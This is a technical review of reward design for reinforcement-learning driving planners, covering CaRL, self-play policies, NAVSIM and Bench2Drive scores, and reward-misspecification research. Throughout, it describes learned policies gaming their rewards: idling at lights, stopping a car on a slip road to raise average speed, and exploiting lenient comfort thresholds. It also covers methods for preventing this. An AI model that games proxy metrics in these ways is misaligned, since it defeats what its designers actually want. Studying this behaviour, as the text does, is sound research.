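The best-known argument for simpler rewards comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. Their planner, also called CaRL, learns in the CARLA simulator. It sees an exact overhead map of the road and the traffic, so it does not have to interpret camera images. Its reward at each step is

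r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. T is a penalty of 1 point for a collision or for running a red light. Each p is a factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a rule and falls when it breaks it:

- Wrong side or pavement: the factor is 0.
- Lane position: the factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, except at junctions.
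- Speeding: it falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it.
- Time to collision: it is 0.5 if a simple forecast predicts a collision within one second.
- Comfort: it loses a twelfth for each of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning that the car exceeds.

The factors for time to collision and comfort stay reduced for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. The drive ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, takes a wrong turn or stands still for 90 seconds, and the car loses any reward it could still have earned.

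Because the factors multiply the progress, a car can't make up for a violation by going faster. At 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the speeding factor is 0.5. The car covers 8 per cent more ground per second than it would at the limit but receives 46 per cent less reward.

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, a planner from 2021 whose reward resembles those of several other CARLA planners. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car's speed, position and direction match target values, which hand-written driving rules calculate at every moment. The car therefore gets constant feedback, but it is rewarded for matching the target values even when the rules produce bad ones.

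One result was a car that waited at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light were red for 30 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moved would match the desired speed 86 per cent of the time, with no risk of a collision. Most of the trained cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably so that they would arrive when it was next red. CaRL's reward avoids this problem because waiting earns nothing and the total for a route is fixed.

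### What larger batches changed

Both planners learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO records some driving and takes a group of the recorded moments, called a mini-batch. It then estimates which small change to the network would have raised the return in those moments, and makes that change. Larger mini-batches make these estimates less noisy and let a designer use data from many simulators at once.

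The two rewards responded to larger mini-batches in opposite ways:

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batches of 256 | Driving score, mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs, given with the standard deviation between runs. The test has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations, such as another car running a red light.

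With small mini-batches, Roach's constant feedback helped, as its designers intended. With large ones, the car often stood still. A stationary car in the right place, pointing the right way, earns good position and direction rewards, and any clumsy attempt to drive could reduce them. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy makes it worse, although a very different policy would be much better. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the noise in small mini-batches helps the learner escape.

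Slower learning may be part of the explanation. With larger mini-batches, the network was updated about a quarter as many times for the same amount of driving. By the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, so it may have needed longer.

CaRL's final score was 64, against 22 for Roach with its original settings. The reward is only one of several differences between them:

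| Cumulative change | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 22 |
| PPO settings borrowed from research on Atari games | 34 |
| CaRL's reward and mini-batches of 1,024 | 38 |
| Small changes to the training and the network | 41 |
| A wider but less detailed view of the road | 31 |
| 300 million samples instead of 10 million, and mini-batches of 16,384 | 64 |

When each reward is used with the mini-batch size that suits it better, CaRL's reward leads Roach's by only 4 points, which is less than the spread between runs with Roach's reward. The largest gain came from training on 30 times as much data. CaRL's simpler reward made that practical because it worked with the large mini-batches that parallel simulation requires. But Jaeger and colleagues do not report a run with Roach's reward, small mini-batches and 300 million samples, so we don't know how much of the final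 gap is due to the reward.

The result may also depend on the algorithm. PPO adds up the rewards that followed an action, so it can learn from rewards that give little immediate guidance. Jaeger and colleagues expect that their reward would be harder to optimize with algorithms that learn mainly from one step to the next, but they did not test any.

### How simple is the simple reward?

Jaeger and colleagues write that their reward "only specifies what to do, not how to do it". This is true in that no hand-written planner chooses the car's speed or path, but the factors for speeding, comfort, time to collision and lane position all concern how the car drives. The lane position factor is usually only a hint. They still needed it when training at scale, because without it the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole road surface, which looked unnatural.

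The comfort factor has little effect in CARLA because its limits are loose. They allow braking at up to 20 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage, and a jerk of 30 m/s³, 15 times the comfortable value. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference data for CARLA's simulated cars, so they chose limits that the learner could easily meet. They warn that the ride might not be comfortable in a real car. The driving score doesn't measure comfort, so the rise from 31 to 64 does not show whether the ride became smoother or rougher.

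Making learning easier also requires limiting the penalty for discomfort. An untrained car jerks constantly, so if the comfort factor could fall to zero, the car would get no reward to learn from. Even a car that exceeds all six comfort limits therefore keeps half of its reward.

CaRL's reward makes a similar compromise on crashes. A car that crashes halfway along a route earns up to 49 points, while a parked car earns none, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing with staying parked. Discounting makes crashes matter even less. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h on a 1 km route, the future progress lost in a crash has a discounted value of at most 4.6 points. Including the 1-point penalty, a crash loses as much reward as about 12 seconds of driving earns. CaRL still hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach, but training on 300 million samples can't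 change how the reward weighs crashes against progress.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, the simulator based on recorded traffic, but there they had to add a term to the reward. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Crashing after finishing did not reduce the reward, so the cars learned to drive aggressively. A bonus for every step without a crash, totalling up to 60 of the 100 points, solved the problem. It also made parking score higher than crashing halfway, since a parked car now earns 60 points and one that crashes halfway earns about 50.

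CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 in nuPlan with replayed traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts to it, making it the best purely learned planner in the comparison. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a second version with a more detailed reward, adding separate terms for comfort, speed and time to collision to the reward for progress, in the same proportions as in the nuPlan score. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, and its comfort score with reactive traffic was 97, compared with 89 for the first. It also trained on twice as much data, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement.

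In early experiments, the same additive reward made CaRL perform worse in CARLA. A car that never sets off gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and time to collision, and PPO got stuck on staying still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may run into it if it stops, so PPO soon learns that driving is better.

### Leaving out manner altogether

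CaRL's reward still specifies much of how to drive, so its success does not show that such terms are unnecessary. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward with no such terms. It also introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark based on the very fast simulator PufferDrive. The policies learn by self-play, with one network controlling every car in the scene.

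The simple reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 points for leaving the road. It also subtracts 0.5 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed. The complex reward raises the fixed penalties for collisions and leaving the road to 3 points each and adds small terms for comfort, lane position, direction, speed and reversing. For example, it subtracts 0.05 points for each step with an acceleration above 3 m/s², so two seconds of hard braking cancel the point for reaching the goal. Neither reward has a term for time to collision or the speed limit.

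Training ran for 10¹¹ steps, counting each car's steps separately. At a tenth of a second per step, that is more than 300 years of driving, and it took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

Distelzweig and colleagues then tested the policy trained on the simple reward in nuPlan with reactive traffic, on the same scenes that Jaeger and colleagues used. The table compares this policy with both versions of CaRL and with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best.

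| Planner | Manner in the reward | Overall score | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | None | 67 | 92 | 63 | 39 |
| CaRL | Penalty factors | 91 | 91 | 92 | 89 |
| CaRL, second version | Added terms | 93 | 94 | 93 | 97 |
| PDM-Closed | Not trained on a reward | 92 | 90 | 94 | 95 |

All four policies made similar progress, but the one with the simple reward scored much lower on comfort and time to collision. It also had more collisions, scoring 91 for avoiding them, compared with 97 or 98 for the others.

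The policy's driving was very rough by BehaviorBench's own measure of comfort, which checks three limits at every step, two on acceleration and one on jerk. In 1,000 busy scenes with rule-based traffic, the policy broke an average of about two of the three limits at each step.

The reward is probably not the only cause. The policy can choose from only seven levels of acceleration. If neighbouring levels were 1 m/s² apart, moving up by one level within a tenth of a second would produce a jerk of 10 m/s³, twice the limit. The policies in the table were also trained in different traffic and receive different information about the road.

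However, a more direct test suggests that the comfort reward still matters at this scale. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another network, also for 10¹¹ steps, that receives its reward weights as an input. Setting the comfort weight to zero raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive.

High nuPlan scores are weaker evidence of good driving than they seem because, as Distelzweig and colleagues point out, following the lane and checking for collisions is almost enough to solve the test. The ranking changed in their busy scenes, which they chose for crossing paths, near-collisions and dense traffic. With rule-based traffic, the self-play policy reached its goal in about 80 per cent of these scenes, while PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, reached it in only 25 per cent. Training with the simple reward had therefore taught the car to deal with other drivers, which is the harder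 part of driving, but not to do it smoothly.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Training at larger scale also did not prepare the self-play policies for other kinds of drivers. The policy trained with the simple reward caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of the busy scenes when driving among copies of itself, 4 per cent with rule-based traffic, and 21 per cent with cars replaying recorded human driving. The last test is especially hard because replayed cars can't react to other cars.

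Distelzweig and colleagues repeated the comparison with rule-based traffic at intervals throughout training. The collision rate did not steadily improve, even as training approached 10¹¹ steps. The complex reward did not help either, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was even wider with it. A reward can match exactly what people want and still produce a policy that fails when other drivers behave in ways it did not encounter in training. Training with more varied traffic is a more obvious remedy than adding reward terms.

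### Combining the policy with rules

Distelzweig and colleagues' solution keeps the simple reward and handles how the car drives in a separate step. At each moment, PDM-Closed proposes its 15 plans. If at least one is safe and makes progress, the car follows the best one. Otherwise, the self-play policy takes over. The planner simulates one second of each of the policy's eight most likely actions and scores the results for collisions, progress, comfort and lane position.

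In the busy scenes with rule-based traffic, this hybrid scored 57 out of 100, compared with 45 for the self-play policy and 24 for PDM-Closed. In nuPlan it scored 92 for comfort, although nuPlan was too slow for the one-second simulations and the planner took the policy's most likely action instead. So the smoothness there must have come mostly from the rules.

The hybrid still needs a formula for good driving, but it applies the formula when choosing an action instead of during training. It also has an advantage in BehaviorBench, because the benchmark scores actions with the same formula the hybrid uses to pick them. Even so, its comfort score in the busy scenes was only 46, up from 28 for the self-play policy. The hybrid can still give a rough ride if all eight of the actions it simulates are rough.

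### When a more capable learner does worse

If a reward is wrong, better learning can make the result worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulations: motorway traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In each, they trained policies on a proxy reward that differed from the true one, and measured both rewards with networks of increasing size.

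In the traffic simulation, learned cars drive among simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys and little acceleration. Pan and colleagues distorted it in four ways:

| Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration counts for too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Lane changes count for too little | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
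| Average speed replaces journey time | Wrong concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed counts only near the slip road | Too narrow a scope | Yes, abruptly |

When networks were rewarded for average speed, a seemingly reasonable substitute for journey time, small ones merged the car from the slip road into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks avoided this slowdown by stopping the car on the slip road and leaving it there.

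Suppose, for example, that there are ten cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all eleven travel at 20 m/s. If it stays put, the other ten can travel at 25 m/s. This raises the proxy, the average speed of all eleven cars, to 22.7 m/s, even though the passenger in the stationary car never arrives.

Across the four simulations, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it fell abruptly. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. For the average-speed proxy, the best of three such measures scored a bad policy as more different than an acceptable one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

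The harmless case, in which the proxy put too little weight on acceleration, is the closest to a reward with no comfort term. It suggests that a term for how to drive doesn't need exactly the right weight. But the proxy still penalised acceleration, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any penalty.

In the Atari game, the true reward was for surviving a long time while moving smoothly, and one proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training did, after an early period in which both rewards rose. Someone who stopped training during that period would have concluded that the proxy was good enough.

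These results are compatible with CaRL's. CaRL's driving score rose with scale because finishing the route without an infraction maximizes both the reward and the score. Pan and colleagues chose proxy rewards that are maximized by different behavior than the true reward. More capable learners got closer to the optimum of the reward they were trained on, and whether that was an improvement depended on the reward.

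### Why a proxy can look right beforehand

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which training on the proxy did harm. They had expected that a proxy might fail only if it had little to do with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this observation to define reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the moments encountered under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

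Average speed fits this definition. In simulated human traffic, moments with higher speeds are also moments with shorter journey times. The correlation breaks down when a learner stops cars on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. (Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for this proxy, but they compared whole drives by their own learned policies.)

The same reasoning applies to comfort. Suppose people want progress and a smooth ride, and the recorded drivers are nearly always gentle. Jerk hardly varies in the recordings, so a reward for progress alone correlates almost perfectly with what people want. That correlation is no evidence that the comfort term is unnecessary, because a learner may try manoeuvres that no recorded driver made.

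Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the learner for moving away from the base policy. They compare how often the two policies encounter each combination of situation and action. The measure, written χ², adds up (new share − old share)² / old share over all combinations. The learner then maximises

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the learner has to stay.

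Suppose a car stands still on the slip road 1 per cent of the time under the base policy, and r is 0.3. A policy that raises this share to 2 per cent has a χ² of about 0.01 and a penalty of about 0.1σ. One that raises it to 50 per cent has a χ² of about 24 and a penalty of 4.7σ, so parking the car is worthwhile only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 4.7 standard deviations.

A common alternative, used in training language models, penalises only differences in the actions chosen in each situation. But in driving, a slight change in steering can take a car off the road after a few seconds. Comparing the situations that a policy reaches detects this directly. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, which included the traffic simulation, penalising differences in those situations gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone.

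If the base policy is gentle human driving, such a penalty could keep a car fairly gentle even without a comfort term in its reward. However, it discourages every departure from human driving, including improvements, and does not penalize bad habits already in the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took a more cautious approach. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If P is the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average, then its true reward must exceed the base policy's by at least

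rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

in standard deviations of the true reward. This holds only if the policy avoids situations that the base policy never encounters.

Under the formula, a weakly correlated proxy gives a positive guarantee only if the policy raises the proxy with close to the smallest possible χ². A policy with a P of 1 always has a χ² of at least 1. At that P, with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is positive as long as χ² stays below 5.3. With a correlation of 0.3, the value that Liu and colleagues chose for the traffic simulation, χ² has to stay below 1.1.

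Liu and colleagues trained their policies for the worst case, so it is unsurprising that these had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the 2024 method. The true rewards were similar. A broader test used 1,000 randomly chosen sets of reward weights at each level of correlation. In the traffic simulation, the new policies generally had higher average returns, with less variation.

They also found that the earlier method's second network, which estimates how unusual each situation is, had received too little training. As a result, policies still strayed into situations that the base policy never encountered. Training the second network for longer greatly reduced this.

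One version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and headway, with unknown weights. This makes the worst case easier to interpret, because the weights show which quantity the policy is most likely to sacrifice. The method's performance declined when the test included quantities that were missing from the list during training, such as journey time. A designer who uses this version therefore still has to list relevant quantities such as comfort, but doesn't have to know how much each one matters.

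## What happens to the manner of driving that a reward leaves out?

Developers often take a planner that copies human driving and use reinforcement learning to raise its benchmark score. The network and the test scenes stay the same, so researchers can compare the planner before and after reinforcement learning on qualities that the reward does not measure. The planner might keep the habits it copied from people even though the reward does not directly encourage them.

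### The score used as a reward

The usual reward is PDMS, the score of the NAVSIM benchmark. A tracking controller steers a simple simulated car along the planner's four-second path, and the benchmark scores the resulting motion:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC, for collisions, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
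- DAC, for staying on the road, is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- EP, for progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover.
- TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
- C, for comfort, is 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning ever exceeds a limit, and 1 otherwise.

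A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. The other three terms form a weighted average. A plan that passes every test and makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 91.7 out of 100. Failing the comfort test lowers that score to 75, as much as making 40 percentage points less progress would. But once the car is within the comfort limits, a smoother ride does not raise the score.

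Those limits are lenient. *iPad* (2025), which describes a planner trained on these scores, gives a TTC threshold of 1 second and a jerk limit of 8.37 m/s³. The danger thresholds for TTC in the car-following literature start at 1.5 seconds, and a comfortable jerk is about 2 m/s³.

The original *NAVSIM* paper acknowledged that PDMS ignores traffic lights, stop signs and fuel efficiency. It also reported that every imitation-trained planner in its main comparison scored 99.8 or 100 for comfort, and concluded that planners learn smooth driving naturally by copying people. The loose comfort test did little harm then because no planner in the comparison was trained to exploit it.

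NAVSIM's second version has a fuller score, EPDMS. *Latent-WAM* (2026) gives the formula as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

The new gates check that the car drives in the correct direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside a junction. History comfort (HC) applies the comfort test to the car's recorded motion followed by its planned motion, so it can detect a jolt where the plan begins.

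Extended comfort (EC) compares two consecutive plans where they overlap in time. Suppose that in one plan the car holds a steady speed, and in the next it brakes gently at 1 m/s² over the same period. Each plan is smooth, but a car that keeps switching between such plans will lurch. The plans fail the test if the size of their acceleration typically differs by more than 0.7 m/s², and there are similar limits for jerk and turning.

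To allow for unusual situations, most EPDMS tests do not penalise the planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene (*Vault*, 2026). The extended comfort test has no such exemption.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) compared planners built on models that process both images and language. It scored four pairs of planners with EPDMS. Each pair was a planner trained only by imitation and the same planner after reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on PDMS.

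PDMS rose in every pair. It went from 86.4 to 90.7 for the smaller ReCogDrive model, from 88.0 to 90.5 for Qwen-Drive and from 76.6 to 85.8 for NoRD. The measures outside the reward mostly got worse:

| Planner | Extended comfort | Lane keeping | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.2 → 27.5 | 97.1 → 90.9 | 86.4 → 81.3 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 85.4 → 21.5 | 96.8 → 89.5 | 86.7 → 80.7 |
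| Qwen-Drive | 63.7 → 19.7 | 97.5 → 96.0 | 85.8 → 82.0 |
| NoRD | 81.9 → 80.0 | 93.3 → 93.2 | 76.3 → 84.5 |

The training method helps explain the falls. In Fu and colleagues' own ReCogDrive runs, the algorithm samples eight plans for each scene, scores each one separately, and makes the above-average ones more likely. A plan therefore gets no extra reward for agreeing with the one before it. Most of the rise in PDMS came from staying on the road and making more progress. The training reward gave progress a weight of 10, compared with 5 in the benchmark.

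The inconsistency could have come from random sampling, since these planners start each plan from random noise. To test this, Fu and colleagues averaged four plans for every scene. Extended comfort rose by only half a point from about 25, so the problem lay in what the planner had learned. The training objective also included a small term for staying close to an imitation-trained planner, but it did not prevent the fall.

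A low score for extended comfort does not necessarily mean a rough ride. Extended comfort measures whether a planner keeps changing its plan, and how much of that passengers feel depends on how the car carries out the plans. PDM-Closed scored 95 for comfort in Distelzweig and colleagues' closed-loop tests, but *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored only 36 for extended comfort on NAVSIM's hard scenes.

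A second study, *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, September 2026), also found a fall in extended comfort. On the real scenes in NAVSIM's hard test, extended comfort fell from 76 to 33 for the smaller ReCogDrive model, from 77 to 20 for the larger one and from 81 to 34 for Qwen-Drive. All three got better at staying on the road and made more progress. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall EPDMS did not clearly change.

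The two studies' results seem to conflict on the ordinary scenes. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that EPDMS rose by 2 points for the smaller ReCogDrive model, while Fu and colleagues found that it fell by 5. Zhu, Qu and colleagues list extended comfort only for the hard test, so they probably left it out of the score for ordinary scenes. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of a total of 16, so a fall of 59 points lowers the weighted average by about 7, which matches the gap between the two results. The same planner's score can therefore rise or fall depending on whether it includes this one comfort term.

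### Why the score did not react

Zhu, Qu and colleagues identify three reasons why a change in driving can leave PDMS unchanged: the formula omits the behaviour, the change does not cross a scoring threshold, or the tracking controller smooths it away before scoring.

To show what happens when a reward omits part of how to drive, they used driving direction, which has no weight in PDMS. They took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speeds. In the resulting 42 matched pairs, both plans stayed on the road, avoided collisions and made almost the same progress. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.8 m in the wrong direction, yet the average scores differed by only 0.002 points out of 100. Making direction a gate, as EPDMS does, would have lowered the wrong-way plans' average score by about 80 points.

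Reinforcement learning had little effect on how often planners drove on the wrong side. The average direction score fell from 98.0 to 96.7 for the smaller ReCogDrive model and from 98.0 to 97.4 for the larger one. Qwen-Drive showed no clear change, and NoRD improved from 94.6 to 96.3. Leaving direction out of the reward allowed it to deteriorate, but wrong-way driving would have done little to raise the reward, so the effect was much smaller than for extended comfort.

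Only 410 of 291,504 plans (0.14 per cent) failed the comfort test. In hard scenes, two versions of the DiffusionDrive planner and the human drivers all typically reached no more than about a third of any comfort limit, so their motion could have become much rougher without changing the score. One of the test's six checks could never fail, because the simulation always recorded the car's sideways acceleration as zero.

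The same lack of resolution affects the choice between plans. The second version of DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 hard scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 in each tie. Some of the tied plans were nearly straight, while others wove from side to side.

However, replacing the threshold with a continuous comfort score did not solve the problem. When Zhu, Qu and colleagues tried three such scores on the two versions of DiffusionDrive, the newer version kept 65 to 98 per cent of its lead over the older one, even though its plans are much more jagged.

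The remaining cause was the tracking controller. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive model's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car's motion. The comfort test measured only this motion, from which the controller had already removed most of the increase.

To confirm this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues edited plans and scored them again. Smoothing the positions in the newer DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70 per cent of the variation in heading but changed the average PDMS by less than 1 point. Evening out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans, without changing the paths, cut the largest speed changes by nearly half and lowered PDMS by 0.02 points.

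If the controller removes the roughness, passengers will never feel it, so it is reasonable for PDMS to exclude it when measuring the whole car. This reasoning fails if someone uses the planner with a different controller, or if the planner reacts badly to the difference between what it planned and what the car did.

### When the car carries out plans differently

Zhu, Qu and colleagues tested this in a simulator called WorldEngine, where the planner receives new images and makes a new plan every half-second. They used 288 scenes, each lasting four seconds, taken from cases that an earlier planner had found difficult. In one condition, the usual controller tracked each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The table shows PDMS before and after reinforcement learning:

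| Planner | With tracking controller | With exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Reinforcement learning helped three of the four planners when they ran with the controller, but seriously harmed them when they ran with playback instead. With playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 after reinforcement learning. With the controller, it fell from 66 to 27.

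Each planner's first plan was identical in both conditions, so the difference arose as the planner responded to its own earlier actions. When Zhu, Qu and colleagues let Qwen-Drive make only one plan per scene, switching to playback changed its score by just half a point.

When it replanned repeatedly, Qwen-Drive kept postponing its braking. In an earlier set of playback tests, 83 per cent of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the next plan typically raised the planned speed for that same moment, by an average of 2.2 m/s. Before reinforcement learning, the next plan lowered it by an average of 0.3 m/s. A reward that scores each plan separately cannot penalise a planner whose plans always include braking that the car never carries out.

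The simulator may have made this worse. In playback, it calculates the car's speed from two planned positions a tenth of a second apart, so a 10 cm error in their spacing changes the speed reported to the planner by 1 m/s. Zhu, Qu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the reversal. A real car cannot follow a jagged plan exactly, so we cannot infer from these results that it would leave the road this often. The results show that a gain measured with one controller may not carry over to another.

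Controllers can distort scores in other benchmarks too. Bench2Drive tests planners on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard controller sometimes steers toward a point on the route instead of following the planner's steering. On a ten-route subset, turning this feature off cut the UniAD planner's driving score from 53 to 20, while VAD's score stayed at 52.

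### A planner that kept its manners

NoRD is the main counterexample. Reinforcement learning raised its PDMS and also improved most of the measures its reward left out. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that its plans became less jagged, and that its scores rose from 81.3 to 82.7 for lane keeping and from 95.7 to 97.7 for history comfort. Extended comfort fell by 2 points in Fu and colleagues' test, but rose by 4 to 5 points in the hard scenes.

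The way NoRD builds its plans probably helped. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cut recorded drives into half-second pieces and grouped them into 2,048 typical movements, and the planner can only string these movements together. Each half-second of a plan therefore resembles something a person did, though the joins between movements can still be abrupt. ReCogDrive can place its points anywhere, which gives reinforcement learning more freedom to produce jagged plans.

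In Fu and colleagues' comparison, AutoVLA, which also builds its plans from a fixed set of movements, scored 83 for extended comfort after reinforcement learning. They had no score from before reinforcement learning, so the change is unknown, but the result is consistent with this explanation.

NoRD also had more room to improve. Rawal and colleagues deliberately limited its imitation training to 80,000 examples and left most of the learning to the second stage. Its final PDMS of 85.8 is slightly below ReCogDrive's score before reinforcement learning. Correcting basic mistakes can improve several aspects of driving at once, whereas a planner that already drives well may have to do worse on some of them to raise its score further.

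NoRD's gains support this, because they came from avoiding failures rather than from driving more aggressively. The share of its plans that avoided collisions and stayed on the road rose from 82 to 92 per cent. Among those plans, progress did not change and the average planned speed fell slightly. Nobody has yet trained NoRD to a PDMS of 90 or more, so we don't know whether it would still drive this way at that score.

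### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive provides a second piece of counter-evidence, but only after a correction to its comfort measure. The original measure divides each drive into one-second segments and calculates the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits based on human driving.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the calculation. It assumed ten measurements per second when the simulator recorded twenty, which doubled every jerk value. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates 57 times too large. As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved failed the test, while a stationary car passed in every second.

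Across eight planners, the correlation between the comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97. Fixing the calculation reduced it only to 0.66, because each second a car stood still continued to count as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road and scored comfort per stretch instead of per second. Stopping no longer raised the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

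| Planner | Time standing still (%) | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Speed relative to traffic | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 46 | 39 | 73 | 135 | 38 |
| VAD | 48 | 46 | 37 | 153 | 46 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7 | 8 | 50 | 212 | 87 |
| TFv6 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 207 | 94 |
| Orion | 23 | 15 | 76 | 152 | 75 |
| SimLingo | 32 | 32 | 26 | 226 | 88 |
| CaRL | 25 | 23 | 72 | 178 | 82 |
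| PDM-Lite | 20 | 23 | 36 | 251 | 97 |

Using the corrected scores and adjusting for speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no clear relationship between driving score and comfort. The original scores had suggested a conflict, since planners with high driving scores tended to have low comfort scores. Faster planners did tend to be less comfortable. With only eight planners to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate conflict between comfort and driving score.

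CaRL, the only planner in the group trained by reinforcement learning, was the most comfortable for its speed. It scored 72 for comfort, while the overall trend predicts about 54 at that speed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe this as smooth driving without a comfort term in the reward.

That description is not quite right, because CaRL's reward did include a comfort factor, though its loose limits gave the car no reason to drive as smoothly as Bench2Drive's test requires. Most of CaRL's smoothness must therefore have had another source. The factors for speeding and lane position may have discouraged sudden movements, and with an exact map, errors in perception could not make the car swerve. (PDM-Lite had exact information too, but scored only 36.)

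CaRL therefore shows that a planner can learn to drive fairly smoothly with almost no direct reward for it. It doesn't show that the omission was harmless, because the comparison doesn't include a version of CaRL trained with a stricter comfort term.

### Adding terms to the reward

Li, Chang and colleagues ran a more direct test with ZTRS, their planner, which chooses from 16,384 fixed plans. They trained it on rewards alone, without showing it what the human driver did in each scene. They divided the parts of EPDMS into three groups and trained a separate planner on each combination below. The safety group covers lane keeping, direction and traffic lights as well as collisions.

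| Reward | Progress | History comfort | Extended comfort | No at-fault collisions | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 98.6 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 97.8 | 85.3 |

The rise in EPDMS from 72.0 to 82.4 to 85.3 is weak evidence that the fuller reward produces better driving overall, because EPDMS includes the terms that were added to the reward. Comfort has 4 of the 16 units of weight in the weighted average, and the improvement in the two comfort scores raised that average by about 3.7 points. That is more than the 2.9-point gain from adding comfort, and the scores for collisions and time to collision fell slightly.

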